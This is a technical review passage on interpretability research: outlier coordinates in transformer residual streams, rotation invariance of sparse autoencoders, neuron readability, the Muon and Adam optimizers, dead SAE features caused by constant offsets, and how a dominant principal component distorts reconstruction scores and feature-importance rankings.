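### What disappears with the special coordinates

A special coordinate can be useful because an analyst can find it simply by looking through the coordinates. For example, one GPT-2-scale model has 768 residual coordinates and no bias in its output layer, and its coordinate 275 comes to control how uncertain its predictions are. If the normalized vector lies entirely along that coordinate, the model predicts roughly the overall frequency of each token. A neuron that recognises a particular fact can push the coordinate's value one way to signal confidence, and a neuron that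 fires on ambiguous text can push it the other way.

The dial arose by chance from the random initialization. The token " the" makes up 3.36% of the training text, and its starting embedding happened to have its most extreme value, −3.72, in coordinate 275. The first training step lowered the output weights in that coordinate for tokens that often follow " the" and raised them for most other tokens. Because tokens that follow " the" also tend to be common in general, MLP neurons could reduce the loss on the second step by making the coordinate more negative. 98% of activations moved that way, and the feedback loop continued in later steps.

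Even here, coordinate 275 holds only about half the magnitude of the direction that best reproduces token frequencies. Coordinates 360 and 573 hold about a quarter each. Coordinate 360 favours tokens that open a document, and 573 favours continuations in the middle of a word. The combined direction reaches a cross-entropy of 7.73 against the token frequencies, where the best possible value is 7.66. The calculation that finds it uses only the output weights and the frequencies, so it would work equally well after a rotation, although the frequency coordinate would no longer be easy to spot by eye. A model trained without special coordinates may well keep the same function in a direction that spans several coordinates. In a two-coordinate toy model trained with gradient descent, the frequency pattern spreads over both coordinates unless one of them starts out much larger.

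Most features do not seem to align with individual residual coordinates. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on the middle-layer residual stream of Claude 3 Sonnet and found that feature activations did not correlate strongly with any residual coordinate. They give no figure for this check, and it covers only one model. Still, an SAE can learn a feature that lies along a coordinate, so the result suggests that little readable content is lost when coordinates stop being special.

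The stream may also have structure that does not depend on fixed coordinates. Guda takes the output-layer direction of whichever token the model predicts and sorts the remaining directions in the stream by how much they vary across prompts. Scrambling the few most variable directions changed the continuation at token 1.2 on average, compared with about token 23 for a random set of directions. Guda also finds that the predicted token's direction is 84 to 87 degrees from the main axes of variation, but this is close to what chance would produce, since random directions in thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular. The definitions involve only directions and variances, so rotating the stream would not change these results.

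### What follows for sparse autoencoders and other tools

Axis alignment by itself should neither help nor hurt an SAE. The training loss that Templeton and colleagues use is

L = E[‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σᵢ *f*ᵢ(*x*) · ‖W_dec,ᵢ‖]

where *f*ᵢ is the activation of feature *i* and W_dec,ᵢ is its decoder direction. Suppose someone rotates the activations to Q*x*. Take any SAE for the original activations, rotate its decoder directions and offset by Q, and multiply its encoder by Qᵀ on the right. Each feature then has the same activation as before, and the reconstruction becomes Q*x̂*. The error keeps its length, and so do the decoder directions, so the loss is identical. Every dictionary for the original stream has an equally good twin for the rotated one, with the same active features, the same dead features and the same unexplained variance. The argument also covers TopK SAEs.

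There are two exceptions in practice. First, the axes matter again if the analyst divides each coordinate by its own standard deviation before training the SAE. Templeton and colleagues avoid this by using one scale for the whole vector. Second, people usually train the SAE with Adam, which depends on the axes, so training might not find both twin dictionaries even though both exist. It is unclear how much this matters for ordinary SAEs. In *Deriving Decoder-Free Sparse Autoencoders from First Principles* (2026), Adam reached a much lower loss than SGD on a small model of a different design, but probes on the two sets of features were about equally accurate, at 93.1% and 93.5%. This is weak evidence that the choice of optimizer need not change feature quality much.

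Rotating a model does not change the size of a dominant direction, because PC1 keeps its share of the variance. Outlier severity is also unchanged, because the mean vector keeps its length and so does the vector of standard deviations, whose squared length is the total variance. Kurtosis over coordinates, the most common statistic in papers on outlier-free training, does change, but an SAE barely depends on it.

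The same reasoning sorts the other tools:

| Tool or statistic | Does rotating the residual stream change the result? |
|---|---|
| Inspecting or ablating single residual coordinates | Yes, each one becomes a mixture of all the others |
| Kurtosis over coordinates | Yes |
| Inspecting MLP neurons | No |
| SAE | Not at the optimum, though training with Adam might make a difference |
| PC1 share, outlier severity, cosine similarity | No |
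| Linear probe, unpenalized or with a squared penalty on its weights | No |
| Linear probe with a sparsity penalty, or on coordinates rescaled one by one | Yes |
| Direct logit attribution and attribution patching | No, both are built from dot products |

If an ordinary model and an outlier-free one differ on any of the "no" rows, the cause must therefore be something other than the axes, such as a smaller dominant direction or different learned features.

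### How readable neurons are in ordinary models

Researchers usually consider MLP neurons poor units of analysis. Templeton and colleagues found that 82% of the features they sampled had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in an earlier layer. Randomly chosen neurons were also markedly less interpretable than randomly chosen features.

Newer evidence is more favorable to neurons. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) studied released Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, whose MLPs multiply two linear functions of the input after passing one through a nonlinearity. They treated each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate units and kept only the strongest activations for each token. They then compared these units with the features of transcoders, which are sparse networks trained to imitate an MLP layer's input-output mapping. At their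 strongest activations, neurons were about as specific as transcoder features, but they were clearly less specific over the full range of activations.

Many transcoder features were also copies of neurons, with encoder and decoder directions that closely matched those of a single neuron. In the late layers of Gemma 3 models, these copies made up 58% of feature activations in the 1-billion-parameter model and 83% in the 27-billion-parameter model. Enlarging one transcoder from 32,000 features to a million only increased the number of features that reappeared when training restarted with a different random seed from 9,800 to 22,000. Roughly half or more of the reappearing features were copies of neurons. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the copies of a small group of arithmetic neurons cut addition accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%.

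The disagreement with Templeton and colleagues is smaller than it looks, because they compared neurons with features of the residual stream. The stream sums the output of every earlier block, so a feature there may draw on many neurons at once. Neurons also miss concepts that transcoder features capture. On 1,500 two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature fired on the phrase itself in 75.6% of cases, while the best neuron almost never did. The Russian word for "red" activated three neurons in Gemma 3 4B that each respond to several things, and none dedicated to the colour. Readable neurons do not guarantee a consistent circuit either. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that circuits built from neurons are specific to a task, but only a small fraction of each one recurs across examples of that task.

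These are ordinary released models, so neurons can be this readable without any effort to prevent outliers. Any improvement in readability from preventing outliers has to be measured against this baseline, including at weak activations.

### Does Muon change the neurons?

If outlier-free training affects neurons, it most likely does so through the optimizer, and alternatives to Adam are no longer unusual. *On MUON optimization* (2026) reports that, among the highest-scoring language models whose optimizer is public, more use Muon or one of its variants than AdamW, the common form of Adam.

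Rotating a gradient matrix on either side rotates Muon's update in the same way, so for a matrix such as W_in, Muon has no preference for the residual axes or the neuron axes. Singh therefore classes Muon as equivariant, along with gradient descent, and finds that Adam, RMSProp, Lion and Adafactor are not. With Muon, only the nonlinearity is left to tie features to neurons. Symmetry alone doesn't determine whether this makes neurons more or less readable. They could become less readable because Adam's pull towards the axes is gone, or more readable if that pull mostly produces outliers that make neurons harder to interpret.

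The contrast is even less clear in real training runs. As lucaslingle describes in *AdamW or Muon?*, AdamW still trains the embeddings, the output layer and the normalization gains in a Muon run. Some Muon variants also make the neuron axes special again. NorMuon, for example, adapts the learning rate for each neuron. SOAP would need its own test because it computes its rotated basis from the gradients, as *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) explains.

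No study appears to have directly compared how interpretable individual MLP neurons are in matched models trained with Adam and with Muon. In the closest work, *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*, Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used each optimizer to train GPT-2 models of 124 and 354 million parameters and several image models. The Muon models handled corrupted inputs better and adapted better to new tasks. Linear probes on their layers separated the right answer from the wrong ones by wider margins, and their hidden states had a higher effective rank, meaning their variation was spread over more directions.

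None of these results is about single neurons, because margins and effective rank are properties of a whole layer. Rotating a layer's hidden activations and the probe together leaves both numbers unchanged but turns every neuron into a mix of the old ones, so two models with identical scores could have completely different neurons.

A high effective rank is also not a reliable sign of a cleaner representation. In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) trained a small linear network to translate between several input and output formats, with only some of the pairings in the training data. With SGD, the shared hidden layer settled at a rank of about 4, the true size of the task, and the network handled the unseen pairings. With a simplified Muon, the effective rank was much higher and the network memorized the training pairings. In a separate test on digit images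 with an added pixel that indicated the label, the network trained with SGD ended up relying more on the digit, and the one trained with Muon more on the pixel.

So the optimizer changes what a network learns, and probably changes the MLPs in particular. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) traces Muon's advantage mainly to the feed-forward weights and to attention's value and output weights. The neurons are unlikely to be exactly as readable as before, but they could be either more or less readable.

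### The warning from SoLU

An earlier attempt to train for readable neurons shows how such a comparison could mislead. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the MLP's activation function with one called SoLU:

SoLU(*x*) = *x* ⊙ softmax(*x*)

The softmax runs over the hidden units, so it preserves activity concentrated in a few neurons and shrinks activity spread across many. Four units at (4, 0, 0, 0) become about (3.8, 0, 0, 0), while the equally long vector (2, 2, 2, 2) shrinks to (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). This makes it harder for the model to store a feature across many neurons. In randomized and blinded tests, considerably more neurons seemed to match a concept that people could recognise.

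The first version of SoLU made neurons more readable but reduced performance. *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)*, a summary that quotes the paper, reports that the loss was equivalent to making the model 30–50% smaller, and that larger models were affected more. One would expect such a loss if networks need superposition. Adding a LayerNorm after the activation function recovered the lost performance and kept the readable neurons. But a LayerNorm can scale small values back up, and the team came to believe that superposition returning through small activations explained part of the recovery. They suspected that many features the model depends on were still not aligned with neurons and had become harder to find.

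Neurons in today's ordinary models are similarly readable at their strongest activations and mixed at weaker ones. A count of readable neurons based only on their strongest activations could therefore rise in an outlier-free model even as the rest of the computation became harder to interpret.

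## How do constant offsets leave sparse autoencoder features dead?

An SAE has to learn its features, and sometimes most of them are dead, meaning they never activate. Simon and colleagues trained SAEs with identical settings on many models and found almost no dead features for GPT-2 but over 70% for AlphaFold3. If 70% are dead, a dictionary of 32,000 features has only 9,600 working ones, and each may have to cover several properties. Within ESM3, a protein language model, the share of dead features ranged from under 20% to over 80% depending on the layer. The cause therefore had to lie in the activations, and Simon and colleagues traced it to constant offsets.

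### Shift and signal

Before training, an SAE's biases are zero and each feature's encoder weights *w* form a random vector of length 1. Splitting the activation *x* into its mean μ and the remainder splits the feature's pre-activation in the same way:

*w* · *x* = *w* · μ + *w* · (*x* − μ)

The shift, *w* · μ, is the same for every input. The signal, *w* · (*x* − μ), depends on what the input contains.

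In the earlier example, one of 1,024 coordinates stays near 1,000 and the others vary with a standard deviation of 1. The entries of a random unit vector are typically about 0.03 in size, so the large coordinate typically shifts a feature by about 31 in either direction, while the signal has a standard deviation of only about 1. The feature therefore has the same sign on every input, negative if the shift is −31 and positive if it is +31. The sign depends on the content only if the feature has almost no weight on the large coordinate.

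The outlier severity γ = ‖μ‖/‖σ‖ is the typical size of the shift relative to the signal. Rotation leaves γ unchanged, so spreading an offset over many axes doesn't protect an SAE. Ten coordinates with means of 316 do as much harm as one with a mean of 1,000.

A large γ leaves features dead before training in two ways. A feature may be negative on every input, so ReLU always sets it to zero. Or it may be positive on some inputs but never among the *k* largest, so TopK always discards it.

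### How many features start dead

The expected share of dead features follows from γ in four steps:

1. Across features, the shifts are roughly Gaussian with standard deviation ‖μ‖/√*d*. For a given feature, the signals across inputs are roughly Gaussian with standard deviation ‖σ‖/√*d*.
2. Among *N* test inputs, the largest signal is about C = Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/*N*) standard deviations above zero, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. For *N* = 100,000, C is 4.26.
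3. A feature is therefore always negative if its shift is below −C‖σ‖/√*d*. Dividing by the standard deviation of the shifts gives the share of such features, and *d* cancels:

   P(always negative) = Φ(−C/γ)

4. When γ is large, the features with the largest shifts fill the top *k* on nearly every input. To enter it, a feature has to reach a level that only *k* of the *n* shifts exceed, which is t_k = Φ⁻¹(1 − *k*/*n*) standard deviations of the shifts above zero. This gives

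   P(never in the top *k*) = Φ(t_k − C/γ)

For *k* = 64 and *n* = 8,192, t_k is 2.42. At γ = 1, the formulas give the share of features that are always negative as Φ(−4.26), or one in 100,000, and the share that never reach the TopK cutoff as Φ(−1.84), or 3.3%. At γ = 15, C/γ is 0.284, and the shares rise to Φ(−0.284), or 39%, and Φ(2.136), or 98.4%. The TopK share includes the features that are always negative, since those never reach the top *k* either.

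| γ | Always negative | Never in the top 64 of 8,192 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001% | 3.3% |
| 3 | 7.8% | 84% |
| 15 | 39% | 98.4% |
| Limit for very large γ | 50% | 99.2% |

On AlphaFold3, where γ is about 15, 98% of the sparse autoencoder's features do start dead. The TopK formula is only a rough guide at low γ, because the signals then help determine which features rank highest. In synthetic tests, the formula became accurate above a γ of about 3.

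The formulas also assume that signals are Gaussian, which fails when activations have heavy tails. In layer 29 of ESM3, the largest signal in 100,000 samples was typically 8 standard deviations above zero, nearly double the 4.26 expected under a Gaussian. Signals this large push some features that the formula counts as dead above zero. At γ = 8, replacing 4.26 with 8 lowers the predicted share of always-negative features from 30% to 16%. In the ESM3 and ESM2 layers where the formula was least accurate, the real share was 5–15% below the prediction. Heavy tails therefore prevent a few of the dead features that constant offsets would otherwise create, so a training method that removed only the heavy tails could leave an SAE with slightly more dead features at the start.

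### Testing the explanation

To test whether offsets cause dead features, Simon and colleagues built synthetic activations from 100 known feature directions in 50 dimensions. Each sample combined five of the directions, and they added a constant to one coordinate to vary γ from about 1 to 50. The number of dead features rose with each increase in γ. They got the same curves when they held the offset fixed and changed the variation around it, so the number of dead features depends on the ratio of offset to variation, not on the offset alone.

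They then measured γ and the share of dead features in 454 layers of language, vision, protein and genomic models, using untrained SAEs. The rank correlation was 0.82 for always-negative features and 0.89 for features that never reached the top *k*. These correlations are strong for a formula with no fitted parameters, but they show only that the order is about right.

Measuring γ on real activations requires first rescaling every token's vector to the same length, because a few very long vectors can inflate ‖σ‖ and hide an offset that affects all the others. Rescaling a token doesn't change which features rank highest on it. In the vision model DINOv3-7B, rescaling raised γ by a median factor of 5.3. Without it, layers with a higher γ appeared to have fewer dead features (correlation −0.61). Massive activations create very long vectors, so γ computed from raw activations can look harmlessly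 low in a model that has both kinds of outlier.

### Why training repairs the damage slowly

A dead feature receives no gradient on its own weights, so it can recover only when other parts of the SAE change. In synthetic data with γ = 20, features whose values had been positive but too small for the top *k* recovered within about 200,000 training steps. The features most aligned with the mean learn to reconstruct it, and later their activations shrink, which lets other features into the top *k*.

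Features that are always negative depend on the SAE's bias *b* to revive. The encoder subtracts *b* from its input, so the shift disappears as *b* approaches the mean μ. When Simon and colleagues froze the bias, these features never revived. A trainable bias reached about 99% of the mean within 200,000 steps at γ ≤ 5, but only about 90% after two million steps at γ = 20. At γ ≥ 30 it reached 50–70%, and 75–90% of all features were still dead.

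The bias learns the mean slowly for two reasons. The gradient on an encoder weight is multiplied by the input, so it grows with the mean, while the gradient on the bias does not. The features therefore learn to reconstruct the mean first, which removes most of the error that would have moved the bias. The bias reached 99% of the mean in 120,000 steps when all the features were frozen, but only 87% after a million steps when they trained alongside it.

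Whether dead features recover during training depends on the absolute size of the mean as well as on γ. AlphaFold3 and layer 9 of ESM3 both have a γ of about 15 and start with about 98% of features dead. But the mean vector has a norm of about 80,000 in AlphaFold3 and 500 in ESM3. After the same amount of training, 98% of features are still dead in AlphaFold3, compared with 83% in ESM3.

Training can also create dead features. When the activations of mean-aligned features shrink, some previously active features fall below zero. At γ = 20, these losses cancelled half the recoveries among features outside the top *k*, and at γ ≥ 30 they cancelled nearly all of them.

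In *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder*, Norton (2026) artificially enlarged the offset of GPT-2's activations and found that further features died during training. At four and eight times the original offset, most of the features that ended up dead had been alive at the start, and most of those died within the first 50 steps. Norton suggests that the size of the training steps contributes. Adam changes each weight by at most about the learning rate, but these changes can add up across a feature's inputs. With 768 inputs of size 1 and a learning rate of 0.001, one step could move a pre-activation by about 0.77. When a large offset makes all activation vectors similar, that step moves the feature's pre-activation in the same direction for all of them. This explanation failed its first test on SAEs and passed only a version of the test that Norton corrected afterwards,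 so the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for the effect of the offset.

### What AuxK does and does not fix

The standard remedy is AuxK, an extra training loss described in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024). It measures how well the dead features with the highest pre-activations reconstruct the error left by the active ones, which gives those dead features a gradient. In the paper's experiments, up to 90% of features died without any remedy. With AuxK, and with the encoder initialized as the transpose of the decoder, only 7% were dead in an SAE with 16 million features.

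AuxK keeps features that are positive but outside the top *k* from falling below zero while the other activations shrink. It applies ReLU before computing its reconstruction, so a feature that is always negative receives no gradient from it. Simon and colleagues also found that AuxK does not make the bias learn the mean any faster. At a γ of 10 to 20, this protection against falling below zero can determine whether most of the dictionary recovers. At γ ≥ 30, most always-negative features have been dead since initialization, and AuxK does little for them.

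In layer 24 of ESM3, where γ is about 8, AuxK reduced the share of dead features at the end of training from about 75% to about 25%, where it levelled off. A low dead count under AuxK therefore doesn't rule out a large offset, so anyone comparing SAEs on two models should also report γ.

### Subtracting the center

If the offset causes dead features, subtracting it before training should prevent them. Simon and colleagues subtracted it by initializing the SAE's bias to the center of the activations, which adds no computation when the SAE runs. Without AuxK, this reduced the share of features dead at initialization from 83% to almost zero on ESM3, and from 98% to less than 5% on AlphaFold3.

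The resulting features were also more useful. On synthetic data with γ = 40, the average best match between a true feature direction and a learned one rose from a cosine similarity of 0.38 to 0.97. On ESM3, the team counted how many of 187 known biological concepts at least one SAE feature could predict with an F1 score above 0.7, where 1 is perfect:

| Dictionary size | Concepts without centering | Concepts with centering |
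|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 61 | 100 |
| 4,096 | 69 | 121 |
| 8,192 | 73 | 127 |

The smallest centered dictionary found 100 concepts, while an uncentered dictionary four times its size found 73. But having fewer dead features does not always mean having better ones. In ESM3, rescaling each token's vector to a standard length without centering cut the share of dead features to about 20%, yet the SAE found fewer concepts than an SAE trained on the original vectors.

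The choice of center also matters. The mean works in most models, but a few tokens with extreme activations can pull it far from the other tokens, as the massive activation did in the made-up table at the start. The geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the activations, is much less sensitive to such tokens. In layer 16 of ModernBERT, a bidirectional language model, 55.1% of features were dead at initialization without centering, 89.0% after subtracting the mean, and none after subtracting the geometric median. Subtracting the mean can therefore be worse than not centering at all when a model has massive activations. Training a model without massive activations would avoid this problem, but so does subtracting the geometric median.

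### When centering is not enough

Evo1, a genomic model, was the only model where centering failed at the chosen middle layer. Centering lowered the share of features dead at initialization from 96% to 73%, and about 58% were still dead after training. Evo1's activations have 4,096 dimensions, but four directions account for 99% of the variance. Features aligned with those directions have by far the largest signals, so they fill the top *k* on every input, with or without an offset. PCA whitening, which equalizes the variance across directions, brought the share of dead features to zero.

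Variance concentrated in too few directions can also cause dead features in language models. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) reports that 87% of features were dead in SAEs with a million features trained on attention outputs from Llama-3.1-8B. Initializing the features in the directions where the activations vary most, and using a version of Adam suited to sparse gradients, cut this to below 1%. The result does not show that SAEs trained on the residual stream have the same problem.

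### What outlier-free training could add

Simon and colleagues could train an SAE with no dead features on every language model they tried, even though language models do have offsets. At initialization, 67.5% of SAE features were dead in layer 5 of ModernBERT and 32.7% in layer 11 of GPT-2, but centering reduced both figures to zero. For avoiding dead features, training a language model without outliers therefore offers little beyond what an analyst can get by choosing the SAE's initial bias well.

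Their language models were all small, however, and their dictionaries had 8,192 features. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* cites an SAE by Templeton and colleagues in which only 12 million of 34 million features were alive. Without a γ for those activations, we can't tell how many of the dead features were due to an offset. Delisle and Tan trained SAEs on centered activations from larger models and still counted only 5,098 of 14,336 features as alive in Qwen-2.5-7B and 9,795 of 16,384 in Llama-3.1-8B. They counted a feature as alive only if it activated on at least about 0.1% of tokens, so many of the others may be rare rather than dead. They also subtracted the ordinary mean, which massive activations can distort. Removing PC1 as well raised the count for Qwen to 7,638, so the dominant direction explains part of the shortfall.

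Even a modest offset can leave many features dead if the SAE is trained at a high learning rate. Norton measured a γ of 0.904 at the input to layer 8 of GPT-2, where the formula predicts only about 1% dead features at initialization. But at a learning rate of 0.003, three times the highest that Simon and colleagues tried, subtracting the mean cut the share of dead features after training from 40.7% to 0.5%. Norton adds a caution about the sparsity penalty in these tests. The result suggests that a model without an offset would tolerate a wider range of SAE settings, but subtracting the mean provides the same benefit.

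Protein and vision models have more room for improvement because their offsets are often much larger, and most features in a standard SAE can die. A version of ESM3 or DINOv3 trained without constant offsets should be far easier to decompose if the activations are not centered. The advantage over using a centered SAE would probably be small, except in models like Evo1, where training would also have to spread the variance over more directions.

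It is also unclear which training methods, if any, would lower γ, because there seem to be no published measurements of it for the models they produce. Gated attention and OrthoAdam may both leave an offset in place. GatedNorm is more promising because it suppresses the outlier dimensions themselves. Qiu and colleagues found that a single gate value for the whole vector reduced these dimensions about as much as a separate gate for each coordinate, though only the separate gates clearly improved the model's performance.

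## How does one dominant direction distort sparse autoencoder scores and feature rankings?

Simon and colleagues propose centering to remove constant offsets, but when a model has massive activations, most of the variance still lies along PC1 after centering. Delisle and Tan show that this concentration of variance distorts two common measures used to judge an SAE, the share of activation variance it explains and how much removing one feature worsens the model's predictions. They trained TopK SAEs with 64 active features per token on the middle layers of ten language models, from Pythia-70M to Llama-3.1-70B, and repeated each run from several random starts.

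### How PC1 flatters the reconstruction score

The usual reconstruction score is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), which is the SAE's squared error divided by the variance of the activations. Write *e* = *x* − *x̂* for the error on one activation and split it into a part along PC1 and a part perpendicular to PC1. The parts are at right angles, so their squared lengths add:

‖*e*‖² = ‖*e*_PC1‖² + ‖*e*_content‖²

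The variance splits in the same way. If PC1 holds a share *w*₁ of it, then dividing the summed errors by the total variance gives

FVU_total = *w*₁ · FVU_PC1 + (1 − *w*₁) · FVU_content

FVU_PC1 is the error along PC1 divided by the variance along PC1, and content FVU is the same ratio for all other directions combined.

Trained SAEs reconstruct PC1 almost perfectly. Less than 0.3% of their total error lies along it, so the fraction of variance left unexplained outside PC1 is FVU_content ≈ FVU_total / (1 − *w*₁), where *w*₁ is PC1's share of the variance. In Qwen-2.5-7B, PC1 holds 99.888% of the variance, and the SAE explains 99.96% of the total. The 0.037% it leaves unexplained is about a third of the 0.112% that lies outside PC1. Copying PC1 and replacing everything else with its average would already explain 99.89% of the total.

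| Model | PC1's share of variance | Total FVU | Content FVU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.0004 | 0.330 |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.0044 | 0.141 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 0.0083 | 0.255 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 0.0086 | 0.227 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 0.0467 | 0.208 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 0.0667 | 0.217 |

The SAE for Qwen scores 180 times better than the one for Gemma-2-9B on total FVU but clearly worse on content FVU. Total FVU would be similarly misleading in a comparison between an ordinary model and one trained without massive activations. Such a comparison has to use content FVU, because the second model lacks the dominant direction that is easy for an SAE to reconstruct, and its total FVU would therefore be higher even if the SAE captured its content better.

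The SAEs do learn something about the content. They leave 14% of GPT-2's content variance unexplained and 32% of Qwen's, while the better of two baselines built from principal components, with 64 coefficients per token outside PC1, leaves 36% and 47%.

### Many ways to rebuild one direction

A TopK SAE can rebuild a single direction in infinitely many ways. Suppose PC1 is the first of three axes and an activation is (1200, 0, 0). Three SAEs could all reconstruct it exactly:

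- The first has a feature along (1, 0, 0), with an activation of 1,200.
- The second has features along (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0.6, −0.8, 0), each with an activation of 1,000. Their second coordinates cancel.
- The third has features along (0.6, 0, 0.8) and (0.6, 0, −0.8), again at 1,000 each.

Any other angle to PC1 gives another exact solution. TopK limits only how many features are active, so the training loss is zero for every solution, and the random initialization determines which one the SAE finds. A feature from the second SAE has a cosine similarity of 0.36 with one from the third. Delisle and Tan count a feature as shared between two runs if its best match reaches 0.7, so these two would count as different.

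A penalty on the size of the activations breaks the tie. The activations sum to 1,200 in the first SAE and 2,000 in the others. In general, if the features have length 1 and their activations *z*ⱼ are never negative, the triangle inequality gives

‖*x*‖ ≤ Σⱼ *z*ⱼ

with equality only when every active feature points exactly along *x*. An L1 penalty, which adds a multiple of Σⱼ *z*ⱼ to the loss, therefore favours one aligned feature.

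The example also shows why features of this kind look important. If an analyst removes one feature of the second SAE, the reconstruction becomes (600, 800, 0) or (600, −800, 0). This halves PC1 and introduces a spurious value of ±800 on an axis where the true value is zero. Removing both features eliminates the spurious value.

Delisle and Tan found features with intermediate alignment to the first principal component (PC1) in all ten models and call them tiles. They measured alignment as the squared cosine between a feature's decoder direction and PC1. Each model has 38 to 106 tiles, about 1% of its live features. Tiles recur in other runs 0–2.6% of the time, while features with almost no alignment recur at the normal rate for their dictionary. Features with an alignment of at least 0.6 recur in every run, but five of the ten dictionaries have none.

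They also measured the cancellation directly. They squared the off-PC1 contribution of each PC1-aligned feature in a dictionary, added the squares, and divided the total by the square of the features' combined off-PC1 contribution. In Qwen this ratio is 457, compared with about 1 for random sets of features.

The proof of non-uniqueness covers only activations that lie exactly along PC1, and real dictionaries may have less freedom. Delisle and Tan retrained only the PC1-aligned features of eight models, from 40 random starts in total. After the same number of steps, none of the new sets came within 1% of the original set's reconstruction error. The PC1-aligned features in a trained SAE may have adapted to the rest of their dictionary.

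### What importance rankings select

Researchers often rank features by ablation, setting one feature to zero and measuring how much the model's prediction loss rises. They use these rankings to choose features for circuits and to find features that make a classifier rely on the wrong cue. In GPT-2, removing a single feature can raise perplexity by 17%. But on average, 47 of the 50 most important features have no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 randomly chosen features.

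| Model | Sharing, whole dictionary | Sharing, top 50 | Top 50 without PC1-aligned features | Top 50 with PC1 bypass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 46.6% | 5.5% | 77.5% | 73.0% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 62.9% | 6.0% | 90.0% | 92.0% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 62.4% | 4.0% | 96.0% | 95.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 47.8% | 6.0% | 95.0% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.2% | 39.5% | 90.5% | 94.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 58.1% | 92.0% | 92.0% | 94.5% |

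In seven of the ten models, the top 50 features recur less often than the dictionary as a whole. The exceptions are the two Gemma models and Pythia-70M, which have the lowest shares of variance along the first principal component.

The rankings mostly reflect the loss caused when removing one feature upsets contributions that had cancelled out. For each of Qwen's top 50 features, Delisle and Tan removed either the part of its contribution along PC1 or the part outside it. Removing the parts one feature at a time raised prediction loss by a total of 5.07 nats for the outside parts and 0.28 for the PC1 parts. Removing all 50 at once raised it by 1.98 nats for the outside parts and 4.43 for the PC1 parts. The model depends heavily on PC1, but removing features one at a time measures that dependence poorly.

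Feature rankings also depend heavily on what replaces the removed value. When Delisle and Tan swapped a feature's positive activations for other positive activations of the same feature, 83% of GPT-2's top 50 features recurred without any correction. GPT-2's extreme tokens closely resemble one another, so a swapped value probably leaves the cancellation nearly intact. In Pythia-1.4B, only 27.5% recurred under the same procedure. Gradient-based rankings do poorly even in Gemma-2-9B, where 16% of the top 50 recurred when features were ranked by activation times gradient.

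The mismatch between importance and reproducibility is confined to the top of the ranking, and in GPT-2 the first 150 features already recur at about the normal rate. Across whole dictionaries, Delisle and Tan find that importance and reproducibility rise together, though weakly, with rank correlations of 0.11 to 0.19. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2 that differed only in their random start, and found that the features that recur in nearly every run carry most of the signal. Removing a random set of these hurt reconstruction and prediction far more than removing four times as many features that almost never recur. This result is compatible with the mismatch at the top because tiles are about 1% of a dictionary, so random draws contain few of them.

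### Which sparse autoencoders escape

If tiling arises because the loss does not penalize activation size, then adding such a penalty should prevent it. Delisle and Tan added a small L1 penalty to the TopK loss on GPT-2. The share of top-50 features that recur rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, while the number of active features and the content FVU changed by less than 1%.

The details fit the two-feature example less well. In that example, one aligned feature should replace the tiles, but the number of partly aligned features rose from 65 to 1,307, and they still made up 73% of the top 50. However, different runs now found mostly the same ones. The penalty also needs careful tuning, since in a separate GPT-2 experiment with clipped gradients, the same penalty strength left almost no features active.

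Other kinds of SAE differ in whether they penalize the size of activations. BatchTopK applies the limit on active features to a whole batch of tokens, JumpReLU gives each feature a threshold, and gated SAEs decide separately whether a feature is active and how strongly. The table gives the share of top-50 features that recur. The ranking covers only the 1,500 strongest features, so some TopK values differ from those above.

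| Model | TopK | BatchTopK | JumpReLU | Gated | ReLU with L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 6% | 33% | 32% | 47% (one run diverged) | 97% |
| GPT-2 | 5.5% | 17.5% | 11.5% | 11% | 100% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 10% | 14% | 12% | 86% | 98.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56% | 62% | 61% | 99% | 97% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 90% | 90% | 75% | 63% | 95% |

Only ReLU with an L1 penalty does well everywhere. The gated SAE's penalty acts on the gates and gives no gradient to the parameters that set only the features' size. When Delisle and Tan penalized just those parameters on GPT-2, sharing rose from 11% to 89%. Applying the same penalty only through the shared encoder left it at 10%. This is good evidence that the lack of a penalty on size causes the problem.

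Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, had already found that ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty are more stable than TopK SAEs at the same sparsity. But the ReLU SAE explained less of the variance in the GPT-2 comparison by Gerasimov and colleagues: 83.3% with 62 active features, compared with 89.2% with 64 for TopK. Adding a small penalty to a TopK SAE seems to avoid most of this trade-off.

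### PC1 bypass

PC1 bypass leaves the training loss alone and changes the input:

1. Subtract the mean of the training activations and compute the PC1 direction **v**₁.
2. Remove each activation's component along **v**₁, which is (**v**₁ᵀ*x*)**v**₁.
3. Train the SAE on what is left.
4. When running the SAE, add the removed component and the mean back to its output.

The language model still receives the PC1 signal, but the SAE no longer uses features to represent it. In the models where the ranking had failed, top-50 sharing rises from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%.

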